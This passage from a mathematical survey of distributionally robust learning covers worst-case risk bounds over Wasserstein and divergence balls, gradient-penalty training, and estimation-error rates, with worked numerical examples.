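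### Order 1: a penalty on the steepest slope

For a Wasserstein ball of order 1, duality leads to a simple bound. Let Λ be the Lipschitz constant of ℓ(z; f) as a function of the whole data point z. At γ = Λ no move gains more than it costs, so the dual loss equals the original loss and

R_P(f; δ) ≤ R_P(f) + δΛ.

Minimising the right-hand side over f is regularised learning: the learner minimises ordinary risk plus a penalty on steepness.

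For example, with f(x) = 3x, the absolute loss is |3x − y|. Suppose the data are unbounded, δ = 0.05, and the distance between two points is the larger of the changes in x and y. A move of length t can raise x by t and lower y by t, which changes 3x − y by 4t, so Λ = 4. For γ ≥ 4, the dual loss is |3x − y|. For γ < 4, it is infinite, because a move of length t can increase the loss by 4t for large t, up to a constant, while the penalty is only γt. The minimum is therefore at γ = 4, and the worst-case risk is exactly the ordinary risk plus 4 × 0.05 = 0.2.

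Liu and colleagues give two conditions under which the gap equals δΛ. For unbounded data, it is enough that the average slope of the loss from some point z₀ approaches Λ along a sequence of points going to infinity. The proof moves a small fraction of the mass of the data points near z₀ to a far point in this sequence, with the fraction chosen so that the average distance moved is δ. The loss on the moved mass rises by nearly Λ per unit of distance. Starting near z₀ instead of at z₀ slightly reduces this rate, but the reduction becomes negligible as the moves get longer.

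Under the Huber loss, moving a few data points far can raise the average loss more than moving every point slightly, even when the average distance moved is the same. With threshold 1, the loss equals u²/2 for residuals u up to 1 in size and |u| − 1/2 beyond. Let Y = 3X without noise and f(x) = 3x, so that every residual is zero and the loss is flat at every data point. Moving all the data by 0.05 produces residuals of 0.2 and an average loss of 0.02. Moving 1 per cent of the data by 5 units produces residuals of 20 and an average loss of 0.195, and moving 0.1 per cent by 50 units gives an average loss of 0.1995. The supremum is again 0.2, but no distribution attains it. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) constructs sequences of distributions that approach the supremum in this way.

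For bounded data, Liu and colleagues require that the slope Λ be reached between z₀ and points at least some fixed distance away, and that every neighbourhood of z₀ have positive probability. These conditions do not suffice for every radius. In the earlier example, the function always predicts 0 and Y is 0 or 1 with equal probability. If responses must stay between 0 and 1, the conditions hold at z₀ = 0 with Λ = 1. The gap equals δ for radii up to 0.5, but at δ = 0.6 it is still 0.5 because the loss cannot exceed 1. The proof requires enough probability mass near z₀ to use up the budget, but here that mass is one half and can move only one unit.

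Liu and colleagues also prove a lower bound for smooth losses by spreading the budget evenly over the data points where the gradient is largest, without relying on long moves. In the Huber example with noise, this bound implies a gap of at least 0.12 at δ = 0.05 if half the data have residuals above 1 in absolute value.

### Higher orders: a penalty on typical slopes

For p > 1 long moves are expensive, so the slope of the loss at the data points matters more than its slope far away. Liu and colleagues show that, for a sufficiently smooth loss and 1 < p < ∞,

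R_P(f; δ) = R_P(f) + δ · E_P[‖∇ℓ(Z; f)‖₁^p*]^(1/p*) + remainder, with p* = p/(p − 1).

The gradient is with respect to the inputs and the response, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. For p = 2, the penalty is the root mean square of this norm. It approaches the mean as p grows and the maximum as p falls to 1.

The formula comes from following the loss along each move. If Δ is the move of a data point, the change in loss is Δ·∇ℓ plus a correction for the change in the gradient along the way. Hölder's inequality bounds the average of Δ·∇ℓ by the penalty, and moving each point in the direction of the signs of its gradient, further where the gradient is larger, attains this bound. The correction depends on how fast the gradient changes. Let H(z) satisfy

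‖∇ℓ(z′; f) − ∇ℓ(z; f)‖₁ ≤ H(z)‖z′ − z‖^min(1, p−1) for all z and z′.

The size of the remainder is then at most

- δ² · E_P[H(Z)^(p/(p−2))]^(1−2/p) for p > 2, and
- δ^p times the largest value of H on the data for 1 < p ≤ 2.

In the noise-free Huber example, the gradient is zero at every data point, so the penalty is zero and only the remainder is left. With H = 16, p = 2 and δ = 0.05, the remainder is at most 0.04. The actual gap is 0.02, which the adversary attains by moving every point by 0.05. With the same function, data and radius, the gap at p = 1 was 0.2, ten times as large.

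The absolute loss has no gradient at zero, so the result does not cover it, but for f(x) = 3x the dual still gives an exact answer. At order 2 the adversary maximises 4t − γt², which reaches 4/γ at t = 2/γ. The minimum of 0.0025γ + 4/γ is 0.2, at γ = 40. The gap is the same as at order 1 because the loss is equally steep at every nonzero residual, and long moves have no advantage.

### Training on the gradient approximation

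Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Principled Learning Method for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization with Local Perturbations*, drop the remainder and train on what is left,

R_n(f) + δ · [(1/n) Σ ‖∇ℓ(Z_i; f)‖^p*]^(1/p*),

where the norm of the gradient matches the chosen distance. Standard gradient software can minimise this objective without searching for a worst distribution. They prove that for bounded data, and a radius that shrinks as the sample grows, it differs from R_n(f; δ) by an amount of order δ^(1+κ). Here κ, between 0 and 1, measures the smoothness of the gradient, and p must exceed 1 + κ. If the gradient is Lipschitz, κ = 1 and the error is of order δ², as in the result of Liu and colleagues for p > 2. That result holds at a fixed radius with an explicit constant, which makes it easier to use in a numerical bound.

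The approximation adds a term of order δ^(1+κ) log n to Kwon and colleagues' bound on the excess worst-case risk. For a binary classification problem with sparse neural networks, they compare this bound with one for ordinary empirical risk minimisation. The bound for the robust method is smaller only when the radius δ is at least of order n^(−1/(2p)), which is about 0.1 for p = 2 and n = 10,000, ignoring constants. Because both are upper bounds, the comparison does not show which method has the lower risk at smaller radii.

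They also tested the method on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. The noisy test images had black or white specks on 1 per cent of their pixels. The table shows average accuracy over five runs with 50,000 training images.

| Data | Test images | Ordinary training | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | clean | 94.1% | 93.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | noisy | 84.1% | 87.4% |
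| CIFAR-100 | clean | 74.4% | 73.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | noisy | 51.9% | 62.1% |

The penalty lowers accuracy by about one percentage point on clean images and raises it by three to ten points on noisy ones. The noise consists of random specks rather than the worst distribution in a Wasserstein ball, so the experiment supports the training method but does not measure how accurate the approximation is. Kwon and colleagues extend the theory to slightly altered training data, such as data produced by Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. If no point moves by more than β, the approximation error grows by at most order β.

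Sahu and Wells train language models with the same penalty at p = 2.

### Fixing the multiplier instead of the radius

Another way to simplify training is to choose γ in advance and minimise

L(f; γ) = E_P[φ_γ(Z; f)] = sup over Q of {E_Q[ℓ(Z; f)] − γW_p(Q, P)^p},

with P_n in place of P. The adversary may now choose any distribution at all, but pays for its distance from P. Liu and colleagues point to a computational advantage: when γ is large enough, the search for the worst position of each point can become a concave problem, which gradient ascent can solve. This requires a smooth loss and a suitable transport cost, such as squared Euclidean distance.

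Duality gives R_P(f; δ) ≤ γδ^p + L(f; γ) for every γ and δ. To find the radius at which the two sides agree, let K_γ(z) be the position to which the adversary moves the point z. Liu and colleagues prove, for continuous losses and data in a closed and bounded set, that equality holds at

δ_γ(f) = E_P[‖Z − K_γ(Z)‖^p]^(1/p),

the distance the adversary chooses to move the data at price γ. On a sample, one can compute it from the moves found during training. A higher γ generally means shorter moves and a smaller radius.

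The matching radius depends on f. In the absolute-loss example at order 2 and γ = 40, the adversary moves each point by 2/40 = 0.05 if f(x) = 3x. If f(x) = 0, the loss is |y|, which has Lipschitz constant 1, and the adversary moves each point by 1/80 = 0.0125. Training with a fixed γ therefore compares the two functions at different radii. The penalised risk exceeds the ordinary risk by 0.1 for the steep function and by 0.00625 for the flat one, a ratio of 16. With the radius fixed at 0.05, the gaps are 0.2 and 0.05, a ratio of 4. Fixing γ penalises steep functions relatively more than fixing the radius does, so the two methods can select different functions.

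At order 1, a fixed multiplier works more like a threshold. If γ is at least Λ, moving a data point never raises the loss by more than the penalty for the move, so L(f; γ) equals the ordinary risk. If γ is smaller, Liu and colleagues bound the increase by (Λ − γ) times the diameter of the data space, which gives no finite bound when the data are unbounded. For f(x) = 3x under absolute loss on unbounded data, the penalised risk jumps from the ordinary risk at γ = 4 to infinity at any smaller γ, so no choice of γ reproduces the finite gap of 0.2.

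## Bounding the estimation error for Wasserstein balls

There are two main ways to bound the gap between worst-case risk under P and under P_n. Lee and Raginsky (2017), in *Minimax Statistical Learning with Wasserstein Distances*, prove uniform convergence for the dual losses φ_γ. Liu and colleagues replace both worst-case risks with ordinary risks, so they need uniform convergence only for the original losses, but the replacement adds a term to the bound that grows with the radius.

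### The gap as a supremum over dual losses

By duality, R_P(f; δ) is the minimum over γ of γδ^p + E_P[φ_γ(Z; f)], and R_n(f; δ) has a sample average in place of the expectation. Let γ̂ be the best multiplier for f̂ on the sample. Using γ̂ in the population formula too can only overstate R_P(f̂; δ), and the terms γ̂δ^p then cancel:

R_P(f̂; δ) − R_n(f̂; δ) ≤ E_P[φ_γ̂(Z; f̂)] − (1/n) Σ φ_γ̂(Z_i; f̂).

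Since f̂ and γ̂ both depend on the sample, the proof has to control all pairs of f and γ at once.

Lee and Raginsky compare f̂ with f*, the best function in F. The gap at f* is subtracted in the opposite order, and the same argument works with γ*, the best multiplier for f* under P. Neither f* nor γ* depends on the sample, so a concentration bound for a single average is enough. For losses between 0 and M, Hoeffding's inequality bounds this gap by M√(log(2/η)/(2n)) with probability at least 1 − η/2. The uniform gap therefore appears only once in the bound on the excess risk, rather than twice, as in 2G_n.

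### Confining the multiplier

The multiplier could in principle be any nonnegative number, and an unbounded range has no finite cover. Suppose that every loss in the class has Lipschitz constant at most Λ in z. A ball of order p lies inside the ball of order 1 with the same radius, so the worst-case risk is at most the ordinary risk plus δΛ. At the best multiplier it also equals γδ^p + E[φ_γ], and φ_γ is never below the loss. Hence γδ^p ≤ δΛ, or

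γ ≤ Λ/δ^(p−1).

The argument works for any centre, including P_n. In the earlier example with f(x) = 3x, absolute loss, order 2 and radius 0.05, Λ is 4 and the limit on the multiplier is 80, while the best multiplier was 40. At order 1 the limit is Λ, whatever the radius.

Lee and Raginsky also give a version that does not require every loss to be Lipschitz. For nonnegative losses, γ̂δ^p is at most the worst-case risk of f̂ on the sample, which is at most that of any other function in F. If one function in F has a loss of at most C₀‖z − z₀‖^p for some fixed point z₀, then γ̂ is at most C₀2^(p−1)(1 + (D/δ)^p), where D is the diameter of the data space. Under squared loss with p = 2, the function that always predicts zero meets this condition with C₀ = 1, because y² is at most the squared distance from (x, y) to any point with response zero. If no loss exceeds M, the condition is unnecessary,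 because γ̂δ^p ≤ M gives γ̂ ≤ M/δ^p.

### Covering the dual losses

Let Γ be the limit on the multiplier and Φ the class of all dual losses φ_γ(·; f) with f in F and γ between 0 and Γ. Two Lipschitz properties reduce a cover of Φ to simpler ones:

- If the losses of f and g differ by at most u at every point z, their dual losses at the same γ also differ by at most u, because the penalty for moving is the same for both.
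- If γ changes by a, the dual loss changes by at most aD^p, because no move is longer than D.

Combining a cover of the original losses at scale u/2 with a grid of multipliers at scale u/(2D^p) gives a cover of Φ at scale u. Its size is the product of the two sizes, so their logarithms add. With Γ = 80, D = 1 and u = 0.1, the grid has 800 points and adds only 6.7 to the logarithm of the covering number.

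The words "at every point z" include points where P puts no data, since the adversary may move a point there. Lee and Raginsky give an example in which the data are spread evenly between 0 and 1 but the data space extends to 2. One function has a loss of 1 everywhere, and the other has zero loss below 1 and a large loss, say 50, from 1 upwards. The second function's loss is zero on every sample, so the Rademacher complexity of the two original losses is the same whether the large loss is 50 or 5,000.

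With order 1 and radius 0.01, however, the adversary can move the top 14 per cent of the mass to the point 1, which gives the second function a worst-case risk of 7.07. If all five training points fall below 0.5, which happens in one sample out of 32, they are too far from 1 for the adversary to move much of their mass there. Robust training then still selects this function, and its excess is 6.07.

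### Ghost samples and random signs

Let S be the largest value of E_P[φ(Z)] − (1/n) Σ φ(Z_i) over Φ. By symmetrisation, the average of S over samples is at most 2Rad_n(Φ).

The argument introduces a second, imaginary sample Z′₁, …, Z′_n from P, called the ghost sample. For each φ, the expectation E_P[φ(Z)] equals the average over the ghost sample, in expectation. Taking that expectation after the supremum instead of before it can only increase the result, so

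E[S] ≤ E[sup over φ of (1/n) Σ (φ(Z′_i) − φ(Z_i))].

Swapping Z_i and Z′_i leaves their joint distribution unchanged and reverses the sign of the i-th term. We can therefore multiply each term by a random sign σ_i without changing the expectation. Splitting the supremum into one part for each of the two samples then bounds the expectation by twice the Rademacher complexity.

This inequality holds on average, but not for every sample. Liu and colleagues state a false version without the expectation. A counterexample is a fair coin with two functions, one that equals 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and its negative. For 100 tosses, twice the Rademacher complexity is at most 0.16, but the gap is 0.5 on a sample of 100 tails. Their main theorem concerns the average excess and does not depend on the false version, but their theorem for a fixed multiplier must also be read as a statement about averages.

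### Chaining

For N functions with values between −1 and 1, the Rademacher complexity is at most √(2 log N / n). The simplest way to handle an infinite class is to cover it at one scale u, apply this bound to the cover, and add u for the approximation.

Chaining uses covers at every scale. It approximates each function by a member of a coarse cover, corrects the approximation with a member of a finer cover, and continues in this way. Finer covers have more members, but the corrections are smaller. Adding up the contributions gives Dudley's entropy integral:

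Rad_n(Φ) ≤ (12/√n) ∫ √(log N(Φ, u)) du,

where N(Φ, u) is the covering number at scale u and the integral runs over all u > 0. The integrand is zero once a single function covers the class.

Chaining often removes a logarithmic factor from the rate, but the constant 12 in the entropy integral bound can outweigh this gain at realistic sample sizes. For the constant functions with values between 0 and 1 and n = 10,000, a cover of 50 functions at scale 0.01 gives a bound of 0.038, while the entropy integral gives about 0.064. The true complexity is 0.004.

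### The theorem of Lee and Raginsky

The last step turns a bound on the average of S into a high-probability bound on S itself. Dual losses also lie between 0 and M, so replacing one sample point changes S by at most M/n. By McDiarmid's bounded-differences inequality, S exceeds its average by at most M√(log(2/η)/(2n)) with probability at least 1 − η/2.

The theorem assumes that

- the data space has finite diameter D,
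- the losses are upper semicontinuous and lie between 0 and M, and
- every loss has Lipschitz constant at most Λ.

Let J be the entropy integral of the original losses, with distance measured by the largest difference anywhere in the data space. With probability at least 1 − η, the excess worst-case risk over F is at most

48J/√n + 48ΛD^p/(√n δ^(p−1)) + 3M√(log(2/η)/(2n)).

The three terms come from covering the losses, covering the multipliers, and the two concentration steps. Lee and Raginsky use a slightly looser concentration step than the one above, which would give a factor of 2 instead of 3 in the last term.

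They work out the constants for a single neuron under squared loss at order 1. The prediction is s(w·x), where w has length at most 1 and s is a bounded smooth function with s(0) = 0. If s is the hyperbolic tangent, the input vector has ten entries and length at most 1, responses lie between −1 and 1, and η = 0.05, then their bound is about 2,460/√n. Since the loss never exceeds 4, the bound is uninformative until n reaches about 380,000. A bound of 0.1 requires about 600 million observations.

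The rate is still 1/√n for the richer class of functions built from a Gaussian kernel. But the constant exceeds 10²⁴ with ten inputs when the kernel width and the radius of the input space are both 1.

### How the bound depends on the radius

At order 1 the radius δ drops out of the bound. At higher orders the multiplier term grows without limit as δ approaches 0, even though the problem at δ = 0 is empirical risk minimisation, which has finite estimation error. *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (2018) criticises the bound for this reason and proposes another. Lee and Raginsky trace this growth to the Lipschitz assumption, which bounds the change in loss by a multiple of the distance rather than of the distance to the power p. For p > 1, a uniform bound using the distance to the power p would force the loss to be constant, even on an interval of the line.

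Most of this growth comes from the proof. Lee and Raginsky integrate the covering number of the multiplier interval over all scales, which gives a result proportional to ΓD^p. But all dual losses lie between 0 and M, so a single function covers Φ at scale M, and the integral can stop there. The multiplier term then becomes

(24/√n) ∫ from 0 to M of √(log(1 + ΓD^p/u)) du,

which grows only like the square root of log(1/δ). The table compares the two versions for n = 10,000, order 2 and M = D = Λ = 1.

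| Radius | Multiplier term in the theorem | With the integral stopped at M |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.8 | 0.44 |
| 0.01 | 48 | 0.57 |

Lee and Raginsky have another theorem in which the multiplier also costs only a logarithm. It needs bounded data and bounded losses but no smoothness. They bound the gap separately at each whole-number multiplier and add up the probabilities of failure. With probability at least 1 − 2exp(−2t²), every f in F satisfies

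R_P(f; δ) ≤ min over γ of {(γ + 1)δ^p + (1/n) Σ φ_γ(Z_i; f) + M√(log(γ + 1)/n)} + 24J/√n + Mt/√n.

Everything on the right except J and M can be computed from the training data. Rounding γ up to a whole number adds δ^p, which does not shrink as n grows.

The excess-risk theorem also applies to a change of population. Suppose an unknown transformation, such as sensor drift, alters the inputs, but each transformed input keeps the response distribution of the original. The learner uses unlabelled data to estimate the Wasserstein distance between the old and new input distributions, then adds a margin for sampling error to get the radius. The ordinary excess risk on the new population is then at most 2Λδ plus the terms of the theorem, with log(4/η) in place of log(2/η). For orders above 1, a larger radius raises 2Λδ and lowers the multiplier term.

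Other researchers have studied how large the radius must be for the training objective to exceed the ordinary risk. Liu and colleagues list An and Gao's *Generalization Bounds for (Wasserstein) Robust Optimization* (2021) among the papers that relate this radius to the complexity of the function class. Such a guarantee bounds a function's risk, but not how far that risk is above the lowest achievable risk.

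### Bounding only the ordinary deviation

Liu and colleagues avoid the dual losses when the radius is fixed. Worst-case risk exceeds ordinary risk by between 0 and δ times the Lipschitz constant of the loss in z, under P and under P_n alike. For a loss with Lipschitz constant 1 in the prediction error, and networks with Lipschitz constant at most K, this gives

G_n ≤ sup over f in F_n of |R_P(f) − R_n(f)| + δ(K + 1).

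The first term is the ordinary deviation, which no adversary affects. The second belongs to the cost of the ambiguity set.

The responses no longer have to be bounded. Liu and colleagues assume only that E[exp(c|Y|)] is finite for some c > 0. They clip each response at a level b, replacing anything above b with b and anything below −b with −b. For a loss with Lipschitz constant 1, clipping changes the risk by at most the average amount cut off, which is at most

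(2/c) E[exp(c|Y|)] exp(−cb/2).

With b = (2/c) log n, this is of order 1/n. The clipped losses are bounded by a multiple of log n, so symmetrisation and chaining apply, but they introduce an extra factor of log n.

If |Y| is exponentially distributed with mean 1, and c = 1/2, this rule gives b ≈ 37 for n = 10,000. The average amount cut off is exactly exp(−b), so b = 9.2 would be enough to reduce it to 1/n. Lowering b reduces the bound on the ordinary deviation proportionally.

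Squared loss is not Lipschitz, so Liu and colleagues clip the responses inside the worst-case risk. The adversary may push responses past the clipping level. For any distribution in a ball of order at least 2, clipping changes the expected loss by at most 8b(δ + δ²) plus a term for the tail of Y. With b = 10 and δ = 0.05, the first term is 4.2. The clipped squared loss can reach a multiple of b², so the estimation term has a factor of (log n)² instead of log n.

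### Covering norm-constrained networks

The ordinary deviation depends on the covering number of the network class. Let the networks have L hidden layers of width at most W and weight norms whose product is at most K. Liu and colleagues build the cover one layer at a time, starting with inputs between −1 and 1:

1. Rescale the weights so that each hidden layer has norm at most 1 and the last layer norm at most K. This leaves the function unchanged, and every hidden value now lies between 0 and 1.
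2. Cover the weights and biases of each hidden layer at scale r. This takes at most (1 + 2/r)^(W(W+1)) matrices per layer.
3. Add up the errors. Replacing a layer by its nearest match changes its output by at most r, and later hidden layers do not amplify the change, so the error after L layers is at most Lr.
4. Cover the last layer at scale v. It multiplies the accumulated error by at most K and adds at most v, for a total of KLr + v.

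Setting r = u/(2KL) and v = u/2 makes the total error u. The logarithm of the covering number is then at most

W(W + 1)L log(1 + 4KL/u) + W² log(1 + 4K/u),

which is of order W²L log(1 + KL/u). For inputs up to B in size, K becomes K·max(B, 1).

The norm cap K appears only inside logarithms, so raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds less than 5 to each. Liu and colleagues compare this with a standard bound based on the pseudo-dimension, an analogue of the VC dimension for real-valued functions. That bound is of order W²L² log(W²L) log(n/u). It does not depend on K, but it has an extra factor of L, an extra logarithm and a dependence on the sample size.

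Integrating the new bound gives an average ordinary deviation of order

√(W²L log(KL)) · log n / √n.

### A covering bound in numbers

Take a network with 20 inputs between 0 and 1, two hidden layers of width 20 and K = 10. It has 860 weights and biases. At scale u = 0.1, the logarithm of the covering number is at most

840 log 801 + 400 log 401 ≈ 8,014,

or about nine per parameter.

Suppose that the loss is the absolute error and that predictions and responses lie between −1 and 1. Subtracting 1 from every loss puts the losses between −1 and 1 and changes no gap. With N networks in the cover, symmetrisation and a cover at one scale bound the average ordinary deviation by

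2(u + √(2 log(2N)/n)).

For n = 10,000 and u = 0.1, the bound is 2.7, which is useless because the losses span a range of only 2. For n = 1,000,000 and u = 0.01, it is 0.31. The entropy integral gives about 1.9 at the larger sample size, so chaining again gives the weaker bound.

### Keeping the multiplier fixed

If the learner fixes γ in advance and minimises the penalised risk L(f; γ) = E_P[φ_γ(Z; f)], there is no need to cover an interval of multipliers. Liu and colleagues use the same decomposition as before, with penalised risks throughout. Dual losses inherit the Lipschitz constant of the loss in f, so a cover of the networks is also a cover of the dual losses, up to that constant. For Lipschitz losses, bounded data and sufficiently large networks, the average excess in penalised risk is of order

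√(W²L log(KL)) · log n / √n + K^(−α/(d+1)).

The second term is the approximation error. No δK term appears because the proof never replaces a penalised risk with an ordinary one.

Liu and colleagues also convert this result into a bound on ordinary risk under P. At order 2, with a loss of Lipschitz constant 1, the ordinary excess over the Hölder class (for α ≥ 1) is at most the penalised excess plus 1/γ, which is 0.025 for γ = 40. This extra term does not involve K, because the network's penalised risk is at least as large as its ordinary risk. The gap between the two risks therefore has to be bounded only for the smooth functions in the comparison class, which have small Lipschitz constants.

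Lee and Raginsky suggest approximating training at a fixed radius by running the fixed-multiplier method for each γ on a fine grid between 0 and Λ/δ^(p−1).

### What each route needs

| | Cover f and γ | Ordinary deviation | Fixed γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | bounded | bounded inputs, responses with an exponential moment | bounded |
| Loss | bounded, Lipschitz in z | Lipschitz, or squared for p ≥ 2 | Lipschitz |
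| Cost of steepness in the estimation bound | ΛD^p/(√n δ^(p−1)) | δK | logarithmic in K |
| Type of guarantee | high probability | average | average |

For bounded data at order 1, the first two routes are easy to compare. With Λ = K + 1, the multiplier term of Lee and Raginsky is 48(K + 1)D/√n. The δ(K + 1) in the bound on G_n is doubled in the excess, giving 2δ(K + 1). The multiplier term is smaller than this when δ exceeds 24D/√n, which is 0.24 for n = 10,000 and D = 1. If the integral is stopped at M, the multiplier term depends on K only through a logarithm.

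Bounding only the ordinary deviation allows heavier-tailed responses, but the resulting bound cannot show any benefit from robust training. Lee and Raginsky observe that the function with the smallest ordinary risk on the sample has an excess worst-case risk of at most its ordinary excess risk plus Λδ. Ordinary training thus has a guarantee of the same form, with one steepness term instead of the three in Liu and colleagues' bound.

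### Faster rates under strong convexity

All the bounds so far decrease no faster than 1/√n, up to logarithms. When a finite vector of parameters θ determines f and the worst-case risk is strongly convex in θ, the excess can fall at the rate 1/n. Strong convexity means that the risk curves upwards at least as much as a fixed quadratic. If θ* minimises it, then

excess at θ ≥ (μ/2)‖θ − θ*‖², for some μ > 0.

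A small excess therefore forces θ to be close to θ*, where the gap between population and sample risk is nearly the same as at θ*. The gap at θ* is common to both and cancels. Suppose the difference between the two gaps is at most c‖θ − θ*‖/√n. Then the learned parameter θ̂ satisfies

(μ/2)‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ c‖θ̂ − θ*‖/√n,

so θ̂ lies within 2c/(μ√n) of θ*, and the excess is at most 2c²/(μn). With c = 1, μ = 0.32 and n = 10,000, the distance is at most 0.06 and the excess at most 0.0006. A uniform bound with G_n = 0.01 would give only 0.35 for the distance and 0.02 for the excess.

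For a linear model under squared loss, μ depends on how much the inputs vary in each direction. If the root mean square of the inputs is at least 0.5 in every direction, the ordinary risk has μ = 2 × 0.5² = 0.5. In an order-2 Wasserstein ball of radius 0.1, measured in Euclidean distance, an adversary can lower the root mean square in any direction by at most 0.1, to 0.4. Every distribution in the ball then has a risk with μ of at least 2 × 0.4² = 0.32, and so does the supremum of these risks. With a radius of 0.5 or more, the adversary could remove all variation in some direction, and this argument would give no positive μ.

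Sahu and Wells use a local argument of this kind for robust regression on relative rewards, which trains a language model by fitting the difference in reward between two answers. They assume that rewards are linear in the parameters and that the data cover every direction of the parameter space. Their uniform argument gives a parameter error of order n^(−1/4). Their local argument improves this to n^(−1/2), so the squared error is of order 1/n.

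At a fixed radius, the best multiplier γ varies with θ, which further complicates the proof. The dual objective is jointly convex in θ and γ when the loss is convex in θ, but it may be flat in γ. A local proof has to either show that the multiplier also converges quickly or fix it in advance. The argument does not cover neural networks, since their risk is generally not convex in the weights.

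## Bounding the estimation error for divergence balls

In a divergence ball the adversary cannot move data, but it can raise the weight of rare, high-loss cases that a sample may miss entirely. Suppose a function has a loss of 1 on one case in 10,000 and 0 on all others. Over a ball of order k = 2 and radius ρ = 0.5, its worst-case risk is about 0.010, a hundred times its ordinary risk. A sample of 1,000 contains no bad cases about 90 per cent of the time. Every sampled loss is then 0, so the empirical worst-case risk is 0 under any reweighting. If the sample contains any bad cases, the empirical worst-case risk is at least 0.033, so no sample of this size gives a value near 0.010.

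### Estimating a moment instead of a mean

By the dual form derived earlier, the learner has to estimate the k*-th root of the k*-th moment of the losses above a shift s, multiplied by c = (1 + k(k − 1)ρ)^(1/k). A single observation can change this root far more than it changes a mean. Suppose n = 10,000 losses are all zero and s = 0. Changing one loss to 1 raises the mean by 0.0001 and the root by n^(−1/k*), which is 0.01 at k = 2 and 0.046 at k = 1.5.

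Duchi and Namkoong prove that this sensitivity determines the rate. For losses between 0 and M, with M ≥ 1, and a single function f fixed in advance, they show that

|R_P(f; ρ) − R_n(f; ρ)| ≤ 10 n^(−1/max(k*, 2)) · c²M · max(c/(c − 1), 2) · (1/k + √(t + 2 log n))

with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−t). The proof has four steps:

1. Fix s and treat the sample version of the dual objective as a function of the n losses. It is convex, and its Lipschitz constant is at most c·n^(−1/max(k*, 2)).
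2. Apply a concentration inequality for convex Lipschitz functions of independent bounded variables. It keeps the objective close to its own average over samples.
3. Bound the bias. The root of a sample moment is too low on average, because the root is a concave function, but only by an amount of order n^(−1/max(k*, 2)).
4. Handle all shifts at once. The best s always lies between −M/(c − 1) and M, so a finite grid of shifts is enough, and the grid accounts for the log n.

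To extend the bound to a whole class, they cover the losses in the supremum norm, which measures the largest difference between two losses at any point. If two losses differ by at most u everywhere, their worst-case risks also differ by at most u, whatever the centre of the ball, so it is enough to bound the gap for the N functions in the cover. The extension triples the bound on the gap and multiplies the probability of failure by N. The excess worst-case risk of the robust empirical minimiser is at most twice the largest gap, so the constant 10 becomes 60. If q parameters determine f and the loss is Lipschitz in them, log N is of order q log n, and the bound grows with q like √q.

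The constants are large. For a single function with k = 2, ρ = 0.5, M = 1 and 95 per cent confidence, the bound is 3.6 at n = 10,000, although no loss exceeds 1. It falls below 1 only when n reaches about 155,000. Shrinking the ball loosens the bound, because c approaches 1 and the factor c/(c − 1) grows without limit. At ρ = 0.005 and n = 10,000, the bound is about 106, even though the worst-case risk is much closer to the ordinary risk, which is easy to estimate.

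### Lower bounds from events the sample misses

The rate is the best possible, though the constants may be loose. Duchi and Namkoong show this with two distributions that are hard to distinguish from a sample of size n. The loss is always 0 under the first, while under the second it is M with probability 1/(4n) and otherwise 0. About 78 per cent of samples from the second distribution contain no positive loss, which makes them identical to samples from the first. The worst-case risk is 0 for the first distribution and, up to a constant that depends on k and ρ, M·n^(−1/k*) for the second. Any estimate is therefore wrong by about half this difference under at least one of the two distributions, with substantial probability.

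The table gives the worst-case risk of the missed event for n = 10,000, M = 1 and ρ = 0.5.

| k | k* | Rate | Data needed to halve the error | Worst-case risk of the missed event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 5 | n^(−1/5) | 32 times as much | 0.033 |
| 1.5 | 3 | n^(−1/3) | 8 times as much | 0.016 |
| 2 | 2 | n^(−1/2) | 4 times as much | 0.005 |
| 3 | 1.5 | n^(−1/2) | 4 times as much | 0.001 |

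For k above 2, missed events matter less than ordinary sampling noise, and a different pair of distributions gives the lower bound. In both, the loss is M with a probability close to

e_c = (1 + k(k − 1)ρ)^(−1/(k − 1)),

which is the smallest probability at which the adversary can shift all the weight onto the event. With k = 2 and ρ = 0.5 it is one half. If the probability is slightly above e_c in one distribution and slightly below it in the other, the worst-case risk is M in the first and a little less in the second. A sample cannot detect a difference in probability of order 1/√n, and the two risks differ by an amount of the same order.

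Duchi and Namkoong show that finding a function with small worst-case risk is no easier than estimating that risk. Their example uses the loss θx, where the learner chooses θ between −M and M, and two distributions under which x is either −1 or a small positive number. Under the first, the positive value is just common enough for the adversary to make the mean of x positive, so the best choice is θ = 0. Under the second, the worst-case mean is still negative, so the best choice is θ = M. A learner who cannot distinguish the two distributions chooses badly for at least one of them. The resulting lower bounds depend on n in the same way as the upper bounds, up to logarithmic factors. How the best bound depends on the number of parameters remained open.

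In these lower bounds, the distribution changes with the sample size n so that the important event always has a probability of about 1/n. If P stays fixed while n grows, any event with positive probability eventually appears many times in the sample. Duchi and Namkoong show that the learned parameter then converges at the usual rate of 1/√n for every k > 1, provided that the losses have finite moments of order 2k* and the dual objective is smooth and curves upwards in every direction at a unique minimum. This result is asymptotic and does not establish how large n must be before rare events stop mattering.

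### Covers that are infinite for simple classifiers

The covering argument gives no useful guarantee for some of the simplest classifiers. The interval classifiers described earlier have no finite cover in the supremum norm at small scales, and Zhou and Liu (2026), in *Rademacher Complexity for Distributionally Robust Learning*, show that the losses of these classifiers have none either. N is therefore infinite, and the lower bound on the probability in Duchi and Namkoong's guarantee becomes minus infinity.

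Intervals are nevertheless easy to learn, because they can produce only 500,501 different labellings of 1,000 points, and classical VC theory uses only this count to bound the estimation error. The supremum norm is too strict because it treats a disagreement at one point like a disagreement everywhere. The ordinary probability of disagreement is too lenient for worst-case risk. If two intervals disagree on one case in 10,000, their ordinary errors differ by at most 0.0001, but their worst-case errors over the ball in the opening example can differ by 0.01.

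### Rademacher complexity and the price of a root

Duchi and Namkoong had left open whether Rademacher complexity could replace covering numbers. Zhou and Liu apply it to the functions (ℓ(z; f) − s)₊^k*, for all f in the class and all shifts s in the interval that contains the best one. With probability at least 1 − η, their bound on the excess worst-case risk is

2c · Rad_n^(1/k*) + 3 · (c²M/(c − 1)) · (log(2/η)/(2n))^(1/(2k*)),

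where Rad_n is the complexity of this class of powers. For 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, each power takes only two values. Rad_n is then at most a constant times √(v/n), where v is the VC dimension, so the bound is finite for interval classifiers.

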